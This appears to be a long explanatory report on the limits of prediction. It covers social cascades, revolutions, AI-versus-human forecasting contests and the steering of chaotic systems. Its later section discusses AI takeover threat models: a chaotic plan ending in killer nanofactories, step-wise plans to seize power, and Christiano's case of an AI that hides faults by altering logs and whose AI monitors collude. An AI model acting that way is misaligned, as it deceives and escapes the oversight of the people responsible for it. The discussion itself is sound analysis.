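A replication with 2,930 older and more international participants fits this explanation. Salganik and Watts found similar inequality but apparently less unpredictability, perhaps because these participants listened to twice as many songs. The replication had only two worlds, so the finding about unpredictability is tentative.

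*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a crowd can correct itself. Some people resist the majority and choose the better option, which gives later people a reason to choose it too. The speed of correction depends on how many people copy. Suppose each person copies a randomly chosen earlier person with probability *c*, and otherwise follows their own taste. If *c* is 1, this is the Pólya urn. If *c* is smaller, the gap between a song's share and the share its appeal would justify shrinks, on average, in proportion to

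*n*<sup>−(1−*c*)</sup>,

where *n* is the number of people who have chosen so far. If half of them copy, halving the gap takes four times as many people. If 90% copy, it takes about a thousand times as many, and the fashion may end before the better song catches up.

### Information cascades

Copying can mislead a crowd even if everyone in it reasons well and wants the right answer. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed this in 1992 with a model of an information cascade, a run of choices in which people copy those before them and ignore their own information.

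Suppose a new product is equally likely to be good or bad. People decide one at a time whether to adopt it. Each has a private signal, such as a quick trial, that is right with probability *p*, above one half. Each also sees what earlier people decided, but not why. If the evidence is evenly balanced, they toss a coin.

Now suppose the product is good. The first person follows their signal and adopts with probability *p*. The second person adopts if their own signal is also right, or if it is wrong and the coin favours adoption, which together has a probability of *p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = (1 + *p*)/2. The first two people can therefore decide in three ways:

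- Both are right, with probability *p*(1 + *p*)/2.
- Both are wrong, with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2.
- They disagree, with probability *p*(1 − *p*).

If the first two people both adopt the product, the third should adopt even with a bad signal, because that signal cancels the first person's good one and the second person's decision still favours adoption. Everyone afterwards faces the same evidence and also adopts, so a cascade has begun. If the first two both reject a good product, a wrong cascade begins in the same way. If they disagree, their signals cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first.

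The chance *W* of ending in a wrong cascade is therefore the chance that the first two are both wrong, plus the chance that they disagree and a wrong cascade starts later:

*W* = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2 + *p*(1 − *p*)*W*.

Solving for *W* gives

*W* = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

If each person's signal is right 60% of the time, the first two people both choose correctly 48% of the time, both choose wrongly 28% of the time, and disagree 24% of the time. *W*, the chance that the crowd settles on the wrong choice, is then 0.28/0.76, or about 37%. Someone who relied only on their own signal would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching the crowd barely helps. A majority vote based on the signals of 101 people would be wrong only about 2% of the time, but once a cascade starts, people's choices no longer reveal their signals.

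A forecaster who knew that the product was good could still predict the crowd's choice only 63% of the time. The first few people usually determine the outcome, and the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is less than 0.1%. Because so little information supports a cascade, a convincing public review can reverse it, which may be why some fads end suddenly.

### Forecasts before and after a post starts to spread

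Social media gives researchers much more data than a market of 48 songs. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues used 852 million tweets from February 2015 to try to predict how many times people would retweet links. Their models made each prediction before anyone had retweeted the post.

Information about a post's content was almost useless for predicting how often it would be retweeted, with an R-squared below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as follower count, raised it to nearly 0.2. The best model reached 0.48, and the user's past average number of retweets did almost as well alone. Martin and colleagues took this as evidence that much of the remaining variation was chance. But they measured content crudely, inferring a post's topic mainly from the title of the page it linked to, so a system that understood the joke or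 the news story might do better.

To estimate how much better predictions could get, they simulated posts spreading through a network of 7 million users. They defined a post's appeal as the average number of further shares each share produced. Even a forecaster who knew a post's exact appeal and which user shared it first could not predict its spread perfectly, because chance determined which followers passed it on.

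| What the forecaster knew | Highest R-squared |
|---|---|
| Exact appeal, the same for every post | 0.93 |
| Exact appeal, averaging 0.2 and varying by 15% between posts | 0.60 |

The ceiling was lower when appeal varied because the more contagious posts sometimes spread very widely, and their cascades varied enormously in size. Errors in estimating appeal also lowered the ceiling. In simulations where every post had an appeal of 0.3, increasing the typical error from 20% to 30% reduced the R-squared from 0.8 to below 0.6. These limits are for a simplified network, and R-squared is very sensitive to a few huge cascades, so the real ceiling for Twitter could be higher or lower.

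Forecasters can do much better once a post has begun to spread. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, studied 150,572 photos on Facebook that people had shared at least five times. About half of the photos that reach any given number of shares go on to double it, so guessing is right about half the time. Given data on the first five shares, their model was right 79.5% of the time. The speed of those shares was the most useful clue, and the content of the photo was the least useful.

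Cheng and colleagues also looked at copies of the same photo that different people had uploaded. The copies spread to very different extents, as songs did in Music Lab. But after observing how each of ten copies began to spread, their model picked the one that would spread most widely 49.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

Martin and colleagues call this method "peeking" and note that it does not show how to create a hit. It can still help a record company decide which song to promote. Unlike in the urn, the first few shares did not determine most of the outcome. For photos that had reached at least 100 shares, predictions of further growth improved steadily as the model received data on more of the first 100. A superintelligence that watched every post could spot many hits earlier than people do, but it would have to keep watching the posts as they spread.

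### Language models as forecasters and as crowds

Language models can read a post in context, which the models of 2014 and 2016 could not. *Forecasting the Buzz* (2025) uses a language model's reasoning to help predict how popular hashtags will become. This could improve estimates of appeal, but chance would still affect how far something spreads.

*Fractional physics-informed neural networks to model social media virality* (2026) predicts how attention to a post on X (formerly Twitter) will rise and fall, given its eventual scale. It does not address the hardest question, which is whether a given post will go viral. Its final sample had only 434 posts, nearly all about technology and startups. Any change to X's recommendation algorithm could make the results out of date, according to the paper.

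A superintelligence could also try to simulate the crowd. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Music Lab design with 168,480 AI agents built on 13 language models. The agents read the titles and lyrics of 48 new songs and decided which to recommend. When the songs were in random order and the agents could see earlier recommendations, their choices moved about nine times as far from their independent judgments as people's had in Music Lab. When the songs were ranked, the shift was about four times as large as people's.

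The comparison with people is rough, because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music. More capable models herded less. When songs were ranked, three of them, including GPT-5, produced slightly more predictable results than people did, but for all 13 models the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal did. Someone who used such agents to forecast a human market could therefore get a confident answer that depended on chance events in one simulation. Running many simulations would give probabilities instead, if the agents copied one another about as much as people do.

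### Revolutions and hidden preferences

Political opinions add a further difficulty because people may have good reason to hide them. People who privately oppose a repressive government may support it in public, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. He argued in 1991 that this is why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Each person has a threshold, the share of the population that must be protesting before they will join.

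In one of his examples, ten people have the following thresholds:

0%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 100%.

The first person protests whatever the others do, so 10% of the population is protesting. Nobody else will join a protest that small, so it stops there. Now suppose the second person has a bad experience at a government office that lowers their threshold from 20% to 10%. They join, which brings the protest to 20%. The third person then joins, bringing it to 30%, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting.

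The same event can have almost no effect in a country that looks identical from outside. If the third person's threshold had been 30% instead of 20%, the protest would have stopped at two people. Before the event, a visitor to either country would have seen one protester and nine apparent supporters of the government.

Kuran cites a survey taken in East Germany a few months after the revolution, in which 76% of respondents said the revolution had completely surprised them. This fits his theory but does not confirm it, since nobody had measured people's thresholds beforehand. His theory also explains why revolutions seem inevitable afterwards. Once the old government has fallen, its opponents can speak freely, and its former supporters have reason to claim they opposed it all along.

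### What access to private opinion would add

If hidden opinions are the obstacle, a government or a superintelligence that could read private messages might predict far more. Music Lab gives some idea of how much knowing private tastes would help. Salganik and Watts used the downloads of participants who saw no download counts to predict how popular each song would be in the ranked worlds. This reduced the forecasting error by only 16% compared with assuming that every song would be equally popular, and by 38% in the replication with older participants. A forecaster who allowed for how copying exaggerates small differences in appeal could probably do better, but worlds with the same tastes still produced different winners.

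Tastes can also change as a fashion spreads. In *Wide Social Influence and the Emergence of the Unexpected*, Arvidsson, Hedström and Keuschnigg (2025) used Spotify data to study how influence widens the range of music people choose, and they argue that this can break the link between what people liked at first and what becomes popular. A perfect survey of tastes could therefore soon be out of date.

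The order of decisions matters in an information cascade. If each person's signal is right 60% of the time, reading everyone's signals would reveal whether the product was good, but a forecaster who did not know the order could still predict the crowd's choice only 63% of the time. Knowing the order too would raise this to 88%. The first two people's signals agree 52% of the time, which makes the outcome certain. When they differ, the forecaster should bet on the first person's choice, which the crowd adopts 75% of the time. Knowing the signals and their order would therefore remove most of the uncertainty in this model. The rest depends on how undecided people choose, which is the hardest part of an individual's behaviour to predict.

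Measuring people's thresholds could be even more useful. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve. In a large country with an average threshold of 25%, protest stops growing at about 4% of the population if the standard deviation (the spread of thresholds) is 12 percentage points. If it is 12.3 points, nearly everyone ends up protesting. Honest answers from about 7,000 people would be enough to tell these two countries apart, so the uprising would be predictable with the right data.

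Real thresholds are much harder to measure. People may not know what they would do in a crowd until they are in one, and they may respond more to their friends than to the national total. A single shooting or broken promise could change many thresholds overnight. People who suspect surveillance may hide their opinions even in private, and a government that foresees a protest may prevent it.

East Germany came close to testing whether mass surveillance makes an uprising foreseeable. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informants in a country of 16 million. On 31 August 1989 its head, Erich Mielke, asked his officers whether an uprising like that of June 1953 was about to break out. One replied that it was not, because the Stasi existed to prevent one, but the Berlin Wall opened ten weeks later.

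The Stasi's failure to foresee the 1989 uprising is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do with the same files. Its officers had recorded widespread discontent, but they had no way to analyse millions of conversations at once and little reason to bring their superiors bad news. A better analyst might have recognised by August that the government was in danger. To predict that the Berlin Wall would open on 9 November, it would also have had to foresee a government spokesman's mistake. He announced that new travel rules took effect immediately, and crowds went to the border that night.

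## How much room is left above the best human forecasters

A better analyst might have learned more from the Stasi's files, but how much more depends on how close the best human forecasters already are to the limit. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the best forecasters have essentially reached it. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools, because much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible and people have already removed most of the rest. They accept that machines far surpass people at chess, but think this is because chess rewards speed and most real tasks do not.

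Narayanan and Kapoor admit it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as stating probabilities slightly too high or too low. A small AI lead would therefore not clearly refute their view, but a large one would.

### How the professionals lost their lead

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots with professional forecasters in a series of contests called FutureEval. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events due within a few months, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. For the bot team, Metaculus picked the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals did not answer, so lucky answers on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. Metaculus combined each team's forecasts,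 using the median for yes-or-no questions.

For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

100 × ln(*p*<sub>bots</sub> / *p*<sub>professionals</sub>),

where each *p* is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 60% and the bots 54%, the bots score about −10.5. The last column of the table converts each season's average into the probability the bots would have given in such a case.

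| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability if the professionals gave 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 60% |

The professionals' lead in the second quarter of 2025 was very unlikely to be luck, with a *p*-value of 0.00001 in Metaculus's analysis. A year later, the lead had almost disappeared. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a *p*-value of 0.935, which means that two equally good teams would show a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. But the same figures imply a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either team could have been several points better.

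Individual professionals still did well. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. But the contest no longer compares unaided people with machines. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and check their own analysis.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. It takes some questions from prediction platforms and generates the rest automatically from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In preliminary results for the data questions alone, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

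This comparison is weaker than Metaculus's. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research shows that teams do better. It adds that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so some systems may mostly be copying the market. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that its 2024 baseline grows less reliable with time.

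By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions. There is less evidence of their ability on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

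### Why parity leaves the ceiling open

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, since no AI has opened a large lead over professional teams. But a head-to-head score compares the two sides only with each other, so it can't show whether both have reached the limit or the bots are still improving and are only level with the professionals for now. Suppose the bots and the professionals both have an average Brier score of 0.12. If the best possible forecaster would score 0.11, they have almost no room to improve, but if it would score 0.04, two thirds of their error is reducible.

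Disagreement between the teams gives a better clue. If two forecasters give an event probabilities *p* and *q*, the Brier score of their average forecast is always

(the mean of their two scores) − (*p* − *q*)²/4.

For example, say one forecaster gives 50% and the other 70%. If the event happens, they score 0.25 and 0.09, averaging 0.17, while a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.25 and 0.49, averaging 0.37, while 60% scores 0.36. So if two equally accurate forecasters typically differ by 20 points, neither can be at the ceiling, because averaging their forecasts would improve on both by 0.01.

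*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that searches the news, makes several forecasts and reconciles them. The system was less accurate than the consensus of heavily traded prediction markets, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the markets alone. The system's forecasts therefore added information that the market consensus lacked.

Agreement among forecasters does not show that their forecasts are as accurate as possible, because they may all be making the same mistake. Alexander reports that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI published its result on one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September. One such surprise could be bad luck. But Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and better forecasters could correct an error that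 always goes in the same direction.

A long plateau would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If bots stayed level with professional forecasters for several years while the models behind them kept improving at other tasks, irreducible error would be the most likely explanation.

### The dispute between Reeves and Alexander

The computer scientist Daniel Reeves expects such a plateau. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he argues that most predictions people care about are "about as hard as predicting next month's weather", and that AI will become only slightly better than people at them. He expects AI to far surpass people at most other things, but compares forecasting to a children's board game that involves no skill. His claim covers the next couple of years, and he says in a footnote that "all bets are off" for an actual superintelligence.

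His evidence comes from *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), which compared betting and prediction markets with very simple statistical models. For American football, the model started from the home team's usual 58% chance of winning and added half the difference between the two teams' recent win rates. If the home team had won 75% of its last 16 games and the visitors 25%, the model gave the home team an 83% chance. For films, the model used only the number of screens and web searches. The table gives the typical (root mean squared) errors.

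| Method | Football, error in the final points difference | Films, error in the natural logarithm of opening revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast for every game or film | 14.5 | 1.90 |
| Simple model | 13.7 | 0.69 |
| Market | 13.3 | 0.65 |

The market's error was only 3% smaller than the simple model's for football and 6% smaller for films. In baseball, where fans and analysts collect enormous amounts of data, the two methods had the same error to two decimal places.

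Alexander replied in August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* He points out that sports are designed to be uncertain. Salary caps and draft systems keep teams evenly matched, so even a large advance in forecasting looks small. In football, replacing the simple model with the market cut the error by 0.4 points, half as much as learning which teams were playing and how good they were. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard. The ratio is the same.)

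Goel and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing team, which made up 37% of the total, and found that the market's error was only about 4% smaller than the simple model's. Alexander's objection is even harder to apply to their film results, because nobody designs films to earn unpredictable amounts. The market's typical error for films was a factor of about 1.9, so a film expected to earn $10 million might easily earn $5 million or $19 million. The small gap between the market and the model shows that traders had little useful information that the model lacked, but others might have been able to learn more, for example by watching the film or interviewing people who planned to see it.

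Alexander also compares sport with the mostly geopolitical questions on Metaculus. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. Football markets beat that by about 0.04 and Metaculus professionals by about 0.13, which he takes as proof that Goel and colleagues' limit does not apply to geopolitics. The difference shows that the Metaculus questions are easier, since many, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, have a nearly certain answer. It does not show that more room is left. Anyone could improve on the professionals' score by at most about 0.12, compared with about 0.21 for football markets.

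### What Alexander's anchors imply

Alexander then estimates how good an AI could become at forecasting. On the scale he uses, professionals score about 35 and Samotsvety, perhaps the best human team, scores 40 to 50. A perfect forecaster would score 100. He considers three possible amounts by which the AI might improve on people. For each, he asks what probability the AI would give, on average, to events that a good prediction market had put at 50% and that later happened.

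These averages understate how much the AI would add. Suppose the AI is well calibrated and moves each 50% forecast up or down by *m*, equally often. Events happen more often after the higher forecasts, so its average forecast for events that happen is

(0.5 + *m*)² + (0.5 − *m*)² = 0.5 + 2*m*².

An average of 54% therefore requires an *m* of about 0.14. The AI would assign a probability of 64% to half of the questions and 36% to the other half, which many decision-makers would consider a large difference. The last two columns of the table are calculated from this formula.

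| Assumed improvement | AI's score | Average forecast for events that happen | Typical move from 50% | Brier score (market: 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as markets over simple models | 56 | 54% | 14 points | 0.23 |
| As large as Samotsvety over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 17 points | 0.22 |
| As large as computers over people at chess | 85 | 62% | 24 points | 0.19 |

The smallest improvement would also be easy to miss. A contest would need about 190 questions of this kind for the AI's lead to be twice the statistical uncertainty, but the spring FutureEval contest had 99 shared questions of all kinds.

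The estimates are weakly supported. The first takes its size from sports and films, although Alexander argues that sports are a misleading guide to geopolitics. The second depends heavily on Samotsvety's score. A score of 50 puts the team 15 points above ordinary superforecasters, and adding another 15 gives 65. But the 50 comes from Samotsvety's own account of its record, and one of Alexander's reviewers suggested 40 for messier conditions. Starting from 40, the same method would give only 45, which Samotsvety may already have reached.

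A deeper problem with the chess comparison is that chess has no chance or hidden information, so a player can keep improving by calculating further. More calculation doesn't help a forecaster who has already drawn every useful conclusion from the available evidence. All three estimates measure past improvement by forecasters or players, not how predictable world events are. Alexander calls them rough, says AI helped with some of the arithmetic, and gives about a 70% chance that AI will eventually far surpass the best human forecasters.

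### Bias, noise and missing information

How much better than the best human forecasters a superintelligence could be depends on which errors they still make. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides forecasting error into three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Noise is variation unrelated to the outcome, as when someone answers the same question differently on different days. The third part comes from lacking information about the outcome or failing to use it.

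If the shared evidence supports a 30% chance, a forecaster who leans 5 points too high and varies randomly by about 10 points adds 0.05² + 0.10², or 0.0125, to the expected Brier score. Averaging four such forecasters with independent noise cuts the noise term to a quarter but leaves the bias unchanged, so the total falls to 0.005. If a document none of them has read would show that half of these cases have a 10% chance and the other half 50%, reading it would lower the best possible expected score by 0.2², or 0.04, an improvement that averaging cannot provide.

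Satopää and colleagues applied their model to three ways of improving forecasts: training people, putting them in teams and picking out the most talented. Reducing noise was important in all three. Good Judgment's *Want better forecasting?* says lower noise was the superforecasters' greatest advantage, ahead of lower bias and better information. A follow-up by the same team, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (2021), found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and draw out more information.

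If much of the past progress came from removing noise, forecasters cannot expect it to continue at the same rate, because noise cannot fall below zero. An AI can already remove much of its noise easily by averaging many attempts at the same forecast. In the spring FutureEval contest, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals on its own, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Weaker bots evidently make some of the same mistakes, which averaging does not remove.

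Further gains would therefore have to come mainly from lower bias and better information. De Neufville wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind, partly because AI can read so much more than people can. An agent built by Preseen, a forecasting company he works with, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another. He thinks AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. He also lists faults that developers could probably fix, such as AI's failure to open some web pages that people can read, and infers that AI is not close to its ceiling.

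This is a better reason to expect improvement than the chess comparison, because it rests on information that forecasters could use and usually don't. But it applies mostly to obscure questions. On questions such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates, thousands of well-paid people have already read the relevant documents.

### How accuracy falls with lead time

FutureEval questions concern events a few months away at most, so parity on them is weak evidence about forecasts years ahead. Sotala cites evidence that geopolitical forecasts approach chance for events three to five years away. But *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) notes that Philip Tetlock's earlier study of experts had no data on whether forecasts beyond that point are futile. The 2024 paper found that accuracy fell for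 events further in the future, at a rate that depended on the region, the period and the kind of event.

In 2022, Tetlock and colleagues checked some forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Experts and well-informed non-specialists had estimated the chances that various countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The experts were more accurate than the non-specialists about the spread of nuclear weapons, but not about border changes. As forecasts reached further ahead, accuracy also fell faster on topics where expertise had given no short-term advantage. This suggests that some knowledge, such as which governments have the motive and means to build a nuclear bomb, remains useful for decades.

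The evidence is limited. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, and they acknowledge that their samples were small and the forecasts hurried. Events that nearly happened would also have changed the results. The experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

Some long-range error comes from poor arithmetic, which any computer could correct. If an event has an independent probability *f* of happening each year, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is

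1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

A 1% annual risk becomes 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. People often raise their estimates too little as the period lengthens, and some give much the same figure for 25 years as for five. An AI would avoid this mistake, but it would still have to estimate the annual risk, which a war or a new government could change during the period.

### An unknown floor in text prediction

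Similarly, developers of language models measure prediction very precisely but still do not know where its limit is. During training, a model predicts the next piece of text, and its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0.11 for 90%. Like the error in predictions of children's grades, part of this loss is irreducible, because a writer can often continue a sentence in several ways. Developers can measure only the total loss, so they estimate the irreducible part by fitting a curve to past results and seeing where it levels off. Suppose successive models have losses of 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125. Each improvement is half the one before, which suggests a floor of 2. If a new training method then reaches 1.9, 2 was only the limit of the old methods.

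*Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, records how well its models predicted unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated from these data that the loss, a measure of prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from computing and data, would have suggested a slowdown. Anyone who had inferred from the 2022 to 2025 trend that little room for improvement was left would have been wrong.

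The same could happen with forecasts of world events, so a few seasons of parity are weak evidence of a ceiling. But a language model can practise on trillions of words and learn at once whether each prediction was right, while there have been far fewer wars and elections to learn from. Some of what will decide the next ones also has not happened yet.

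## Whether strategic advantage depends on long-range prediction

AI systems now forecast world events about as well as the best human forecasters, but some people fear that a superintelligence would have much greater foresight. It could then defeat humanity with a plan whose steps nobody would understand until too late, just as a chess program may sacrifice its queen for an advantage that appears many moves later. Limits on prediction would protect people if such a victory required predictions years ahead, but would protect them much less if a superintelligence could win with short-range predictions and frequent corrections.

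### Plans with chaotic links

In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger describes an extreme version of such a plan. An AI that can only talk tells its operator something that slightly changes the operator's tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events, too complicated for any human to follow, that ends with nanofactories that could kill everyone. Heninger argues that no intelligence could carry out this plan because the chain would pass through something chaotic at some point. He accepts that few people's worries about AI depend on this story.

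A long plan can be likely to fail even if each step is fairly reliable. A plan with 20 steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds only 12% of the time (0.9<sup>20</sup>). If the planner notices when a step fails and can retry it once with the same chance of success, each step works 99% of the time. The whole plan then succeeds 82% of the time, even though the planner is no better at predicting. This improvement depends on being able to recover from a failure, though, and a failed step in an attempt to seize power might alert the people who could stop it.

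### Whether intelligence matters less over long periods

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that greater intelligence helps less as plans reach further ahead. Sophisticated forecasts beat simple rules of thumb over short periods, but chaos removes that advantage beyond some point. They therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They also think the relevant contest is between an AI with long-term goals and people who have AI tools for short-term tasks, such as writing software and finding security flaws. An AI that far surpassed unaided people might have little advantage over people with such tools.

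As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues had compiled for men in various occupations.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 |
| Economists | 1.0 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 0.9 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
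| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |

Barak and Edelman think politicians and chief executives make longer-term decisions than the other groups do, but their scores are lower. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to have scores in the top 0.1%.

Heninger objects that leaders may also need other qualities, such as charisma, and that selecting for these would lower their average intelligence score even if intelligence helped them just as much. Suppose one job goes to the most intelligent 1% of people and another to the 1% with the highest total of intelligence and charisma, and an extra point of intelligence helps equally in both. If the two qualities are unrelated and vary equally, average intelligence is about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in the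 first job and 1.9 in the second. In the Swedish data, chief executives of larger companies, who presumably have to plan for more people and over longer periods, also have higher scores, which fits poorly with Barak and Edelman's conclusion.

Heninger agrees that chaos reduces the benefit of additional intelligence, but he does not think it makes good decisions easy. Finding the best rules of thumb for a chaotic system, and knowing when to use them, can be very difficult. He thinks people with narrow AI tools would probably be unable to compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. He sees Barak and Edelman's argument as a reason to expect a smaller gap than many people do, but not a gap close to zero.

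### Danger without exceptional foresight

Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, shares Barak and Edelman's doubts about an AI that wins through long-range plans people can't understand. But he thinks AI could become dangerous without such plans. Suppose a company trains an AI to write software and rewards it when the software seems to work well. The AI may learn to hide faults by changing logs or suppressing complaints. If the company discovers this months later and trains the AI not to do it, the AI may stop tampering altogether, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that nobody will ever discover. In the second case, the company has accidentally created an AI with a long-term goal. The AI could pursue that goal with no more foresight than a person has, relying on superhuman skill at short tasks.

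People might use other AI systems to catch such behaviour, but Christiano points out that those systems could have the same fault and side with the systems they monitor. However, a company has good reason to fix tampering that costs it money, and some of the tampering would probably be discovered. This disagreement is about training and oversight, so it would remain unresolved even if Barak and Edelman are right about long-range planning.

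Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objects to the comparison with chaotic systems such as the weather. The systems that chaos theory usually describes eventually settle into a fixed pattern of variation that doesn't depend on their starting state. A forecaster can learn almost nothing from today's weather about which days will be rainy next year. But wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries without settling into such a pattern, so an early advantage in them can last. A company that builds a second factory this year will probably still produce more in ten years than it would have otherwise, even if nobody can predict its share price next week.

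Barak replied that simple rules capture most of what is predictable over long periods, and that people can use those rules as well as an AI can. For example, anyone can work out that investing early is a good idea. This limits the advantage an AI would get from knowing about growth, but an AI that was better at building factories or inventing things would still grow faster.

Alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a good planner would choose plans that do not depend on unpredictable events, just as a skilled pinball player keeps the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Someone who has to reach another city by noon does not need to predict the traffic if there is a reliable train. This argument is weaker when there is no reliable way to reach the goal. A superintelligence that wanted to win a particular election might find that every plan depended on the unpredictable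 choices of voters.

### Steering instead of predicting

Von Neumann hoped to deal with unstable weather by controlling it. According to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, the famous line "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control" is how the physicist Freeman Dyson, in his own words, described a talk von Neumann gave around 1950. Dyson thought von Neumann was wrong, because a small push to a chaotic system would only move it from one unpredictable path to another.

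Dubé and Després (2000), in *The Control of Dynamical Systems*, explain how Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke answered this objection in 1990. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many paths that repeat forever, but they are unstable, so the slightest deviation from one grows. The system repeatedly comes close to each path, so a controller can wait until it is near the desired one, then use small pushes to keep it there.

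The doubling map has a path that alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. Doubling 1/3 gives 2/3, and doubling 2/3 gives 4/3, whose fractional part is 1/3. Suppose a controller can add or subtract up to 0.01 at each step. The method then works as follows:

1. Wait until the number is within 0.005 of 1/3 or 2/3. From a random start, this takes about 100 steps on average.
2. Measure the deviation *d* from the path. Without a push, the next deviation would be 2*d*.
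3. Apply a push of −2*d*, which cancels the next deviation.
4. Measure again and correct any deviation that remains.

In general, if the system multiplies a small deviation by *a*, and each unit of push moves the next value by *b*, the right push is

−(*a*/*b*) × *d*.

The controller can work with imperfect measurements. If the instrument can be wrong by up to 0.001, each correction leaves a deviation of up to 0.002, which the next correction removes before it can grow. The number stays within 0.002 of the path for as long as the controller keeps working. A forecaster who had the same instrument but could not push the number would lose track of it after about nine steps. The controller can predict roughly where the number will be a million steps later, because its pushes will keep the number near the path.

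With two variables, the system often behaves like a ball on a saddle, which rolls towards the centre along one direction and away from it along another. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method pushes the system onto the inward direction, and its natural motion then carries it towards the centre. Dubé and Després note that experimenters soon showed that the method works in real physical systems. Some versions don't require the system's equations, because an experimenter can learn from observations how large the push should be.

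### How much measurement steering needs

The data-rate theorem gives the minimum amount of information that a controller needs. *Control Capacity* (2017) explains it with a system whose deviation from a target, *x*, changes at each step according to

next *x* = *a* × *x* + push + noise.

The controller can keep *x* within bounds only if it receives more than log<sub>2</sub>|*a*| bits of measurement per step. If errors grow fivefold at each step, it needs more than log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.3, bits per step.

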